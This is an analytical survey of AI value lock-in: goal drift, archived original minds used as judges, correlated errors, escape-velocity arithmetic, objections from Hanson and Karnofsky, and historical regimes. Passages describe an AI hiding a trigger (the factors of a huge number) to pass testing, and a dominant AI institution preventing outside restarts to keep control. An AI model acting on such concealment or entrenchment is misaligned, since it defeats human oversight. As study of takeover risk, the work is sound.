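Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but it doesn't prevent a correctly running program from changing its own goals as it learns. Human values shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, probably in part because such shifts helped our ancestors reproduce. AI developers might be able to build systems without many of these causes of drift, but not without learning.

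The danger is greatest if an AI's goals are spread through its habits of thought, as human values seem to be. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) finds that the values of large language models similarly lack unity. These AI systems learn from enormous collections of writing by people with many different values, so the models' answers to different prompts can imply inconsistent values.

If advanced AIs are like this, an institution can't preserve their goals by locking a file that contains them. It could store the whole mind, including its conflicts, but the mind's answer to a hard question might then depend on how someone phrased it. Successive rulers could therefore get different answers from the same perfectly preserved mind.

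Even a cleanly separated goal can lose its meaning, because an agent defines its goal using its own model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) and argues that the agent must resolve it before it can plan.

Suppose an institution's founders tell it to protect every human life. Centuries later, people have begun to store copies of their minds on computers, and many keep backups that they have never run. The instruction has not changed, but the institution's behaviour now depends on whether deleting an unused backup counts as killing somebody, a question the founders never answered. This kind of concept shift can lead two institutions with identical instructions to act in opposite ways.

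Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects more generally that immortality doesn't make values stable. He notes that companies, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and that software is also immortal but "consistently rots". He also sees good reasons to doubt that an AI would have a separate module for its values.

Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, draws the opposite lesson from software because an operating system behaves the same way after its hardware is replaced. Both observations are correct. A program usually rots because programmers have to adapt it to changes in the systems around it, but an archived program run on an exact copy of its original machine would keep giving the same results. Hanson's objection is therefore much stronger against an institution that has to work in a changing world than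 against the archive that stores the institution's original values.

### Asking the original minds to judge

As their main defence, Finnveden and colleagues propose to keep using that archive. Whenever the institution faced a new or very important question, it would start a fresh copy of the original mind, which would have had no chance to drift, and ask it for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

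But a fresh judge would know nothing about the world since its creation. To rule on the backups, it might need to learn centuries of history and technology, and whoever briefed it could influence the ruling. Learning all this could also change the judge's values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing many copies in different ways, with the evidence in different orders. The copies could advise on how to brief one another and then discuss the answer.

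The institution would also need to tell drift from a reasonable response to new facts. *AGI and Lock-in* lists three warning signs. A well-informed judge might plainly contradict the original values. A less-informed copy might hear a faithful summary of the judge's reasoning and be sure that the reasoning broke a rule the copy never wanted broken. Or the ruling might depend on something the judges themselves consider irrelevant, such as which argument they heard first.

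The test with the less-informed copy could reject a good decision or miss real drift. Leaving out a few crucial facts can make almost any good decision sound terrible. Finnveden and colleagues therefore say the institution would need either a strict definition of a faithful summary or a very high bar for rejecting the better-informed judge. But a high bar would miss some drift, and somebody would have to apply the definition to subjects the founders had never heard of.

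Most everyday work wouldn't need a ruling from the original mind. An AI that did short, familiar tasks could be reset to a tested state after each one. An AI engineer that had to study a subject for years couldn't be reset so often, but copies that had spent much less time on the subject could check each new design before anyone built it. The copies might not be able to tell whether every decision was the best one, but they would only have to stop the catastrophic ones.

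Testing would catch some disloyal systems but not all. Suppose an AI planned to behave well until it saw the factors of a certain huge number. It could check the factors by multiplying them together, but testers who didn't know them couldn't stage that situation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising any system that receives a kind of input nobody could have tested. They also hope that tools for reading an AI's internal computations would reveal such plans. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eventually make its AI systems highly transparent, if it chose its designs for that purpose and accepted large sacrifices.

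### Why many judges might make the same mistake

A majority vote could also remove random drift. If each of five judges had an independent 1% chance of getting a question wrong, the majority would be wrong only about 0.001% of the time, as with the five copies of a bit. Some armies use a similar safeguard when they require two people to launch a nuclear weapon. Voting works best for approving or rejecting a single plan, because judges who each devised their own plan would rarely propose the same one.

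Independence is much harder to achieve for judgments than for memory chips. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so that two accurate models don't look correlated merely because both answer correctly. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models that shared a developer or basic design. Judges copied from a single mind would share far more than a developer, so their errors would probably agree even more often.

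Briefing the copies differently would help with mistakes that come from the briefing, but not with a weakness that every copy inherited from the original mind, such as a tendency to accept a certain clever but false argument. Once any judge needed to know that argument, all the copies could change their minds together.

Some shared errors would threaten the founders' values without making the institution less permanent. If every copy of the original mind misunderstood "democracy" in the same way, the institution would pursue the wrong goal for as long as it lasted. Good error correction would make this mistake harder to fix, since the system would treat an attempt to correct it as drift.

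### Halting philosophy or technology

If an argument kept making the judges disagree or seem disloyal, a cautious institution could refuse to consider it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that weak AIs could learn to recognise the argument and keep it from everyone else. When the institution had to decide a related question, it could choose a clearly safe option, even if that wasn't the best one. It could also stop all unnecessary philosophical inquiry, including other people's if it had the power. Values that careful reflection would undermine might then last indefinitely because nobody was allowed to reflect on them.

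An institution that kept doing philosophy might not be able to preserve whatever values it chose. If there are moral truths that every capable thinker eventually discovers, institutions with very different initial goals might end up behaving in much the same way. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that the claim that many different values could last would then be false for such institutions. It would still hold for institutions that refused to look into certain questions.

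The most extreme way to keep values unchanged is to stop all technological and social change. An institution that never faced a new situation would have little to learn and no new cases to interpret. This argument is much stronger for a few million years on Earth than for billions, because a society that stopped developing technology too early could not leave Earth before the expanding Sun made it uninhabitable.

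A singleton that wanted all reachable matter could not stagnate so early. It would have to develop interstellar probes and learn how to use unfamiliar star systems, which would expose its AIs to the kinds of new experience that might change their goals. It could expand first and freeze its technology later, but it would have to keep its goals unchanged during the period of rapid change.

### Resets and deliberate errors as a defence against lock-in

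Formation Research agrees that error correction could preserve an AI's values for a very long time. To prevent this, it suggests adding random noise to the numbers that make up a neural network, building systems that wear out, or forcing systems to restart regularly. Noise would probably make an AI worse at everything, not just at holding on to power. The group also admits that these ideas might fail against a system that could redesign itself, so it proposes them only for roughly human-level AIs.

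The proposal to restart AIs seems to conflict with *AGI and Lock-in*, which recommends frequent resets to keep values the same. The effect of a restart depends on who controls it. If the institution restarts one AI while thousands of others keep working, the institution removes any drift in that AI's values and loses nothing. If outsiders can restart the whole system at once, they might be able to take back control while it is down, so a dominant institution would have a strong reason to prevent anyone from having that ability.

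### Disasters, rivals and people who leave

Natural disasters are the easiest threat to deal with. Those large enough to threaten civilisation are rare, and they would endanger people mainly by filling the air with dust that would block sunlight for a few years. An AI civilisation could prepare by keeping power sources that don't depend on the Sun. It could also spread its equipment and stored minds around the planet, so that any surviving site could rebuild the rest.

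Rivals are harder to deal with because they can plan. Past regimes fell to foreign enemies, rebellions and disputes over succession. A dominant institution would have no foreign enemies on Earth, and its AI officials would not age, nor would they rebel if they stayed aligned. Finnveden and colleagues argue that it could build enough loyal AIs to outnumber everyone else and watch anyone who might become dangerous. The institution might need to prevent only weapons of mass destruction, the growth of a competing institution, and unauthorised departures into space.

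Surveillance might not need to cover what people think. Human dictators suppress ideas because they depend on soldiers and officials who might be persuaded to switch sides. An institution whose AIs stayed loyal could let people complain freely, unless certain ideas could make the AIs' values drift. MacAskill suggests that a regime could also design its population to approve of it, so that nobody would want to rebel.

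People who left without permission could build their own civilisation and eventually become strong enough to attack the institution, so it would have to police every launch site. But Finnveden and colleagues think unauthorised departures would probably stop being dangerous once the institution controlled all accessible resources in space.

All of these protections depend on the institution already being dominant. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers could establish it if they agreed to do so and gave it the power to defend itself. The paper doesn't show that they would agree, or that one power could impose such an institution on the rest. It also excludes alien civilisations, which might be stronger than the institution when the two first met.

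### Colonies that can't consult one another

On Earth, one central group of judges could interpret the institution's goals for everyone. Finnveden and colleagues prefer this to giving every AI its own understanding of a complicated set of values, because slightly different interpretations could grow into conflicts. But central judges would be little help to a colony that had to wait thousands of years for an answer or was too distant ever to get one.

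Each colony would therefore need its own copies of the original minds, along with a record of past rulings. Copies of the same judge that saw the same evidence in the same order could give the same answer without any contact. But colonies would have different experiences. One might face the question about backups in its first century, while another might never face it. Each ruling would also affect how later judges understood the rest of their values. The founders could reduce these differences by settling as many questions as possible before the first probes left.

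A tiny failure rate per colony could still produce many failures. If an institution had one colony in each of 20 billion galaxies, and each colony had a one-in-a-million chance of abandoning the original values, about 20,000 would do so. This would hardly matter if those colonies stayed in their own galaxies, since 99.9999% of colonies would still hold the original values, but it could matter a great deal if they wanted to expand and could capture their neighbours.

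Both easy defence and easy attack would leave some risk to the original values. If defence is much easier, deserters can't spread, but loyal colonies can't force them to return to the original values either, so those values would survive almost everywhere but not everywhere. If attack is easier, loyal colonies could crush a small rebellion, but the weapons they kept for this would be dangerous if their own values drifted.

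### Feasible and likely are different claims

Finnveden and colleagues argue that extreme stability is feasible, not that it will happen. They are more confident that values can be stored and protected than that drift can be prevented. They accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to create an institution whose goals its founders could never change. They also accept that most people might reach similar views about what is good after thinking for long enough, in which case it would matter much less who controlled the institution.

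However, values might stabilize without a deliberate plan. If society had invented every important technology, people no longer died of old age, and anyone could easily align AIs with any goal, many ordinary causes of change would disappear. Values could then settle, as long as no set of values gave its holders a competitive advantage.

Leaders might also want stability for selfish reasons. AI could speed up technological and political change so much that a person would live through as many wars and revolutions as now happen over centuries. Rulers who only wanted to survive and keep their positions might have to create a much more stable political order, and extending that stability further might then take few extra resources. Finnveden and colleagues consider disagreement among the powerful a larger obstacle than the resources required. They speculate that AIs built to enforce a compromise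 could help overcome it, which would make permanence more likely after the kind of merger or treaty that bargaining theory describes.

Lock-in also becomes more likely over time if there is a constant yearly chance of entering a stable state. At 0.1% a year, the probability would be 63% after 1,000 years and more than 99.99% after 10,000. A society could avoid this by steadily reducing the yearly chance, for example with a permanent ban on institutions that can't be changed. But a ban that reliably lasted for millions of years would itself be a form of lock-in.

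## Arguments about permanence: whether such an outcome could be undone

A constant yearly chance of entering a stable state adds up to near-certainty over time, but so does a constant yearly chance of that state breaking down. Permanence therefore depends on how fast the chance of breakdown falls, and on what would be left to recover afterwards.

### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People who call an outcome irreversible sometimes mean that nobody can change it. A footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures* series compares this to an "absorbing state", which a random process can enter but never leave. Because the universe is expanding, for example, a singleton could never call back probes it had sent to the most distant reachable galaxies, even if it regretted sending them.

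Others mean that somebody could change the outcome but nobody will. This case led MacAskill to prefer the term "path-dependence". An AI that wanted only paperclips could hand its factories back to people, but would have no obvious reason to.

An outcome can also be irreversible because nobody can rebuild what was destroyed. MacAskill includes the loss of species and the preservation of information among past events with lasting effects. If an entity killed everyone and kept no genomes, brain scans or libraries, humanity could not be brought back even if the entity collapsed or changed its mind within a century. This kind of permanence therefore doesn't depend on the entity remaining stable for billions of years.

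If humans went extinct, another civilisation might still take their place. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation at more than 50% if most other mammals survived, because Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Even if all life on Earth died, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If both chances were exactly 50% and independent, the chance that the region would stay empty would be 25%.

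These are rough guesses, and they fit a natural disaster better than an AI takeover. MacAskill notes that an AI civilisation would plausibly keep aliens out. An AI that dismantled the planets would also leave no mammals to evolve.

### How small risks add up

If a regime has the same probability *r* of ending in each period, its chance of lasting *n* periods is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A regime with a 1% risk of collapse per century would last about 10,000 years on average, which is very stable by human standards. Its chance of lasting a million years (10,000 centuries) would be 0.99<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. To have even odds of lasting a billion years, a regime would need a yearly risk of about 7 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, or one in 1.4 billion. For a trillion years, the risk would have to be a thousand times lower.

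*Until the stars burn out*, a LessWrong post, applies this kind of reasoning to the assumption that a locked-in state would get almost everything civilisation could ever use. This holds only if the state's chance of ending in any given period is extremely low. A state with a 1% chance of ending each century would last, on average, 0.001% of a billion years. If the yearly risk were low enough to give it even odds of lasting the full billion years, the average would rise to 72%.

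A short-lived regime could still have very large effects, which whoever replaced it would inherit. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, 10,000 years would be more than enough time to dismantle Mercury and launch probes at every reachable galaxy.

No regime could confirm that its risk of failure was low enough just by waiting. A regime with a yearly risk of 0.3% would have a 5% chance of surviving for 1,000 years, so surviving that long would be only moderately strong evidence that the true risk was lower. To justify a figure like one in a billion, the regime would need a good theory of how it could fail, or experience from an enormous number of colonies. The colonies would provide less evidence than their number suggests if they all had the same hidden flaw.

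### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity doesn't assume that risk stays constant. In it, a government uses each secure period to prepare for one twice as long, so it wouldn't need the technology for permanent rule when it first took power. He took the name from "longevity escape velocity", the point at which life expectancy rises faster than people age. People could then start to live indefinitely before anyone had invented a treatment that would keep them alive forever.

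For this to work, the risk must fall fast enough. Let *h*(*t*) be the risk per year at time *t*, and let *H*(*T*) be the total of those risks up to time *T*. The chance of surviving until *T* is

*S*(*T*) = *e*<sup>−*H*(*T*)</sup>.

If *H*(*T*) stays below some finite limit however large *T* gets, the regime has a positive chance of lasting forever. MacAskill notes that this requires the yearly risk to fall faster than 1/*t*.

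A regime doesn't meet this condition if it faces a 10% risk of ending in its first ten years and again in each later period, with each period twice as long as the one before. Its yearly risk falls to about one in six billion by the 27th period, but each period adds as much to the total as the one before, so its chance of survival keeps falling towards zero.

If the 10% risk instead halves with each new period, the total stays finite. The chance of survival, 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, levels off at about 81%, so the regime is as likely to last forever as to last a billion years. Nearly all the danger comes early, so a regime that survived the first five periods (310 years in total) would have a 99.4% chance of lasting forever. Anyone who wanted to prevent permanent rule would therefore have to act near the beginning, probably before the rule looked permanent.

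MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity, and he suggests that the founders of the United States might have done so. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in a modified form for more than 250 years. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI systems then enforce institutions based on the same values, the founders will have influenced the very distant future in a direction they would have liked. More could also become fixed over time. For example, a group might first secure its own power and later make particular laws permanent.

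The arithmetic shows that escape velocity is possible, but not that any real regime would achieve it. There may be some risks that a regime can't reduce. If these added up to one in a million per year, its chance of lasting a billion years would be *e*<sup>−1,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>−434</sup>, even if it eliminated every other risk. Its chance of lasting a million years would still be about 37%. The escape velocity argument therefore supports a very long-lived singleton much better than one that lasts until the stars go out.

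### Whether an open society must eventually close

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argues that societies opposed to lock-in would keep getting new chances to change their minds, while a society that favoured it might need only a few years to make it permanent. If digital people ran much faster than human brains, a great deal of political history could take place before the end of this century.

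This works like a ratchet only if leaving a stable state is much harder than entering one. Suppose an open society has a 0.1% chance per year of entering a stable state, and each stable state has a 0.01% chance per year of breaking down. In the long run, the world would spend 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, of its time in some stable state. But each would last only about 10,000 years on average, and its values might have nothing in common with those of the next. The first stable state would settle the long-run future only if its risk of breaking down was zero or fell quickly enough.

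The argument also requires an open society's chance of closing to persist. If that chance were 10% in the first century and halved every century after that, the society would have an 81% chance of never closing.

### Why the risk might keep falling

The broadest objection to claims of permanence is that history has been in constant flux, so whatever anyone does now will eventually "wash out". MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is wildly unpredictable while it spins, yet the ball always settles in one slot. The comparison is useful but proves little by itself, because a wheel stops when friction uses up its energy. Applying it to history depends on whether the causes of historical change are also running out.

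MacAskill gives two sets of reasons to think they are. The first concerns new ways to control the future, including the AI-run institutions already described. The second concerns the disappearance of events that used to ruin such plans.

Immortality would remove one of the oldest limits on power. Digital minds don't age, and AI-driven medicine might stop ageing in biological people too. Immortality would also give rulers a purely selfish reason to care who governs in 500 years, whereas a ruler who expects to die in 20 years needs an ideological or family reason to care.

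People who did choose to die could still design their successors. Most future beings will probably be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. MacAskill points out that this could lock in a society's values without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop once each generation designs the next to share its values.

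People might also change themselves in ways that make their values permanent. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who chooses to be certain of his faith, so that no evidence could rationally change his mind, and a party loyalist who makes her loyalty irrevocable to prove how deep it is. Ordinary people might come under social pressure to make themselves permanently horrified by whatever views their community condemns. Some preferences would also be self-sustaining. Someone who wants to obey a certain teacher, and wants to keep wanting this, has no reason to undo the change.

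Self-modification would turn the second kind of irreversibility into something close to the first. The zealot could have reconsidered before the change, though he probably wouldn't have, but afterwards he might be unable to unless somebody else altered his mind.

Disruptions might also become rarer. At technological maturity, there would be no new inventions to upset the balance of power. Long before then, better forecasting could stop rulers from losing power through simple mistakes.

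The last source of disruption is attack from outside. Even without a single world power, such attacks could end if territory were much easier to defend than to take. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until somebody invented a better way to attack, but at technological maturity there would be no better way left to invent. The owner of a star system might also deter invaders by credibly threatening to destroy whatever they came to take. Two countries could also sign a treaty with no end date if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it.

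An AI singleton would have some of these advantages from the start, since it wouldn't age or need to raise children. Technological maturity would help it only later. During its early growth, when the risk must fall fastest for it to reach escape velocity, it would go through more technological change than any government in history.

### Ways out

The most peaceful way to undo such an outcome would be for the singleton to change its mind. Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* defines goal preservation as preventing goals from drifting unless the current goals approve of the change. By this definition, a singleton that aimed to do whatever people would want after careful thought could change its policies completely and still preserve its goal. A singleton that wanted only paperclips would have no such reason to change.

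Tomasik argues that agents that act for the sake of consequences have a strong incentive to preserve their goals, but that doing so seems very difficult in complicated systems, especially chaotic ones. He is unsure whether a superintelligent civilisation would ever succeed. He warns that even if it did, its goals might have drifted far from present human values before it made them permanent.

Internal decay could happen even if nobody wanted change. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson describes how large software systems become harder to modify over time. Programmers add features haphazardly, so parts that were once separate come to depend on one another. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but almost every large system is eventually thrown away and replaced. Legal systems also grow more tangled, though the emperor Justinian managed to simplify Roman law.

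Hanson wonders whether a world government would decay like these systems or keep renewing itself as an industry with many competing firms does. He leaves the question open and suggests that a very simple, modular government might be safer. His evidence on firms is especially relevant to escape velocity because a firm's risk of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age, though older firms tend to grow more slowly.

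When a firm decays, its customers can go to a competitor, but a singleton could decay for a very long time without anyone to replace it. It might therefore become wasteful and inflexible long before it lost power, and the inflexibility could even help to preserve bad rules.

A shared technical failure, such as a bug in software that every site ran, would be more sudden. Hanson lists a "single point of failure" among the general drawbacks of global governance. Such a failure might let people take back control if any were still alive. Otherwise, it would leave only broken machines, or surviving fragments that might start competing with one another.

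The risk of contact with aliens is different because it should rise with time, and the singleton could not remove it by governing well. However, aliens might only stop the singleton from expanding past a border, and they would have no particular reason to restore human values inside the singleton's territory.

Every entity would eventually run out of usable energy. Cold Takes argues that digital people would need so little that they could avoid running short for billions of years. An entity that used everything as fast as possible would run out much sooner than one that rationed its supplies. But running out would end the outcome without undoing it, because nothing would be left to build a better one with.

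Most of these exits would therefore change the singleton's values without restoring ours. Suppose its values drifted at random among 1,000 equally likely value systems, ten of which would be acceptable to us. Over a long enough period it would probably reach one of the ten, but it would hold acceptable values only about 1% of the time. Deliberate reflection might do much better than random drift if the one reflecting already cared about getting the answer right.

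### Hanson's objections

Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, accuses MacAskill of mixing up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and imposes those values everywhere. In the other, nobody takes over, but long competition in a stable universe makes the "fittest" values the most common.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that immortality isn't enough for the first process. He doubts that immortal beings would have stable values, and he finds it easy to imagine many of them competing indefinitely. Until recently, people thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria certainly compete. Hanson thinks the only scenario in MacAskill's book that could produce a permanent takeover is "foom", in which one AI very quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he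 has long doubted that this will happen. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so its rule wouldn't really be "forever".

MacAskill's 2025 essay gives two good answers to the claim that lock-in needs one runaway AI. First, he expects AI progress to speed up so much that even a small lead could make one country or alliance dominant. Second, if defence is easy enough, whoever owns each star system can keep it, so lock-in doesn't require anyone to take over. The first answer still assumes a period of extremely fast progress, so it won't persuade anyone who shares Hanson's doubts about that.

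The point about aliens is correct, but a billion years is about 200,000 times as long as recorded history. It would make little difference to people who had lost everything to a singleton that aliens would one day end its rule.

MacAskill's book suggests a "long reflection", a safe and stable period in which humanity debates what is good before doing anything irreversible. Hanson argues that any central power strong enough to enforce such a pause, or to stop some cultures from outcompeting others, could itself cause lock-in. He expects values to converge much faster under a regulator than through competition.

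MacAskill's book acknowledges a "lock-in paradox": society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent worse ones from becoming permanent. In Forethought's later series, he suggests making new global institutions explicitly temporary. That would help only if the institutions gave up power when their terms ended. His own account of escape velocity strengthens Hanson's objection on this point, because it explains why they might not. A government could use a ten-year term to secure power for the next twenty.

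### A weak point in Karnofsky's case

Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. He admits in Cold Takes that lock-in is one of the weakest points in that argument. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supports it, only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, which partly fills this gap.

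Karnofsky thinks technology could greatly reduce most causes of change, including death, the arrival of new generations and the limits of government control. Competition between societies is the exception, because a government with total control at home could still face attack from abroad. Hanson had raised the same point against him.

Karnofsky replies that competition might end in several ways. The first developer of advanced AI could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy. Or space settlements might be easier to defend than to attack. He says only that competition "might - or might not" last.

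A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, raised a similar doubt. If many immortal entities with conflicting values fought one another, natural selection would continue, and some might choose to create new beings with different values. The future would then be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. Strong defences could stop the fighting, but they wouldn't stop an entity from filling its own territory with new kinds of minds.

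But even endless competition could have a predictable result. Karnofsky suggests that it might fill most of the galaxy with digital beings that do little except strive for resources, much as in Bostrom's "all-work-and-no-fun" scenario. Individual empires would rise and fall, but the kind of being that ran them would stay much the same. He contrasts this with "true dynamism", in which societies deliberately protect diversity, and perhaps even randomness, to keep the future open.

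Karnofsky also argues that even if lock-in were impossible, this century could still be humanity's last chance to influence the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. Billions of unpredictable years might follow without humans ever regaining control, so the loss of human influence could be permanent even if nothing that replaced it lasted.

### Stated probabilities

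MacAskill gives the most specific published estimate. He expects events this century to settle about a third of today's uncertainty about the value of the long-run future, as measured by variance, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread.

An expected fall of a third in the variance could reflect a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing. It could also reflect a certainty that the century settles some questions and leaves the rest open, so the figure should not be read as a one-in-three probability of lock-in. MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI systems disempowering people. Those two causes together therefore account for less than a sixth of the total variance, and a permanent singleton is only one of the ways they could happen.

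MacAskill also puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will begin within ten years at "over 1 in 3". To support his view that permanent effects could come soon, he cited forecasts on the website Metaculus in 2025 that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. These figures don't cover what would happen afterwards.

Other writers mostly express their confidence in words rather than numbers. Finnveden and colleagues call it plausible that an institution could achieve stability over trillions of years if it tried. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, a later paper, argues that events this century "might" fix values, institutions and the distribution of resources indefinitely. Karnofsky considers lock-in a serious possibility but is "far from confident" in his reasoning.

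Researchers do not appear to have surveyed experts on the likelihood of a permanent singleton with alien values. Surveys of AI researchers have covered human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, but either could also happen with many competing AI systems, or under a singleton that later collapsed. Estimating the probability of the full scenario would also require asking whether one entity would win, how much matter it would use and how long its values would last.

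## History and biology: what past unions and regimes show

Nobody has observed a singleton, so the closest evidence comes from states that absorbed their neighbours, rulers who tried to make their regimes permanent, and organisms that merged into larger ones.

### From bands to a world state

People first lived in small hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. More recently they have added regional alliances and international organisations. Bostrom argues that if this trend continues, it will lead to a singleton. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated in 1978 that the world had hundreds of thousands of independent political units around 1000 BC, whereas it now has about 200.

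But large unions often break up. The Mongol Empire split into four after its ruler Möngke died in 1259 and his brothers fought over the succession. The British Empire held about a quarter of the world's land around 1920, and Britain has only a few scattered territories today. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires dissolved. By this measure, the world has moved away from a single state over the last 80 years.

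Bostrom counts international bodies as the next level up. He points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he thinks another catastrophe could increase support for a singleton. But neither body could overrule a great power. Japan and Germany announced in 1933 that they were leaving the League, and any of five countries can veto a UN Security Council resolution. These bodies are evidence that cooperation has grown, but not that authority is passing to one agency.

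The last step to a single state may also be harder than the earlier ones. Many states grew because their people wanted protection from a neighbour, and a world state would have no neighbour to fear. But *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a world government has been technically feasible only for a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence against one forming later. The trend makes a singleton more plausible, but we can't use it to estimate how likely one is.

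### Why totalitarian regimes changed

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted just over 12 years, from January 1933 until its military defeat in May 1945. The economist Bryan Caplan discusses this and other cases in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes that is excerpted in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving the country towards a market economy.

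Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. He thinks the main problem for a totalitarian regime is finding successors who still believe in it. Communist officials who saw that people in the West were richer and happier lost faith in their own system. A regime could shield its future leaders from the outside world, but it would then fall dangerously far behind its rivals. North Korea has roughly done this. It has passed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, and is now far poorer than South Korea.

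Caplan concludes that the greatest dangers are technology that helps solve the succession problem and political movement towards world government. A digital singleton would combine the two, since it wouldn't age and would have no rival societies to fall behind.

His account depends on new leaders differing from old ones, which they might for several reasons. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan argues that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, so later generations of dictators are usually an improvement. He still considers China very lucky to have got Deng instead of a second Maoist fanatic. On the podcast Horns of a Dilemma, Joseph Torigian of American University discussed his research, which found that Khrushchev and Deng won power through intrigue and promises to supporters. If he is right, their colleagues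 didn't choose them because they wanted reform.

Succession would then be rather like a lottery. According to Prospect, two sick old men ruled briefly after Brezhnev died in 1982, before Gorbachev took over. If each new leader had an independent 10% chance of being a reformer, a regime would have a 65% chance of getting at least one in ten successions, while an entity that never changed its leader would have no chance of getting one through succession.

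### How much difference a ruler's death makes

Stalin had a programme to extend his own life. *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports that Caplan thought there was an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if the programme had worked. But Sandberg, who had built a statistical model of political leaders, estimated that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

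Sandberg's model estimates how a leader's age affects the risk of losing power, so he can calculate what would happen without that effect. Dictators in his data rule for about 12 years on average. Their risk is high at first, falls as they get rid of competitors, and then slowly rises again, partly because of age. Few die of natural causes, and most lose power to the people around them. Immortality would therefore give others more time to overthrow most dictators.

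The average is less reassuring about extreme cases. If 2% of ageless dictators ruled for 1,000 years, they would add about 20 years to the average. Sandberg's figure is much lower because his model assumes that ageless dictators would face the same dangers from insiders as past ones did. An AI with loyal copies of itself in every important post might not face those dangers.

Data on dictators' natural deaths also seem to contradict Caplan. In Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examine all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases the regime, which they define as the group in power and its rules for governing, was intact a year later. After other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figure was 43%. Even highly personal dictatorships,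 which lacked a strong party or military, survived the leader's death 78% of the time. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) gives a similar figure, about 80%.

This comparison understates how much a leader's death matters. Leaders who die in office have usually outlasted their enemies, averaging 16 years in power compared with seven for other leaders, and they leave behind an elite that chose to support them. More importantly, a regime can survive while its policies change. Communist parties stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died, so both cases count as survival, even though life in each country changed enormously. Caplan can therefore be right that succession changes what a regime does, even if it rarely brings the regime down.

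*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) provides better evidence that individual leaders matter. It compares successful and failed assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004. Since luck often decides whether a bullet hits, the countries in the two groups should otherwise be similar. Successful assassinations of autocrats led, on average, to lasting moves towards democracy.

But when a dictatorship falls, another often replaces it. In *Autocratic Breakdown*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) collected data on 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010 and found that about half of all regime changes were from one dictatorship to another. People living under a bad singleton would have the same reason not to assume that its collapse would bring something better.

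### Beliefs that disappeared and institutions that lasted

Between 1209 and 1229, crusaders sent by Pope Innocent III and his successors attacked the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France that the Church considered heretical. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, says the crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Historians disagree about the number of deaths and about how organised the Cathars were. But nobody has revived the sect as a living tradition, so a power that lasts only decades can eliminate a set of beliefs for good.

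Destroying the Cathars didn't make the Church's position permanent. The printing press, then a new technology, helped Protestantism spread across Europe after 1517, and parts of southern France became Protestant strongholds.

Japan held back a technology for much longer. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted gun-making during more than two centuries of peace and near-isolation. *AGI and Lock-in*, citing Jared Diamond, describes this as almost complete suppression, though historians have found that many farmers kept guns to protect their crops. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government began to rearm. The policy had depended on there being no well-armed outsider, and under a singleton there would never be one, at least on Earth.

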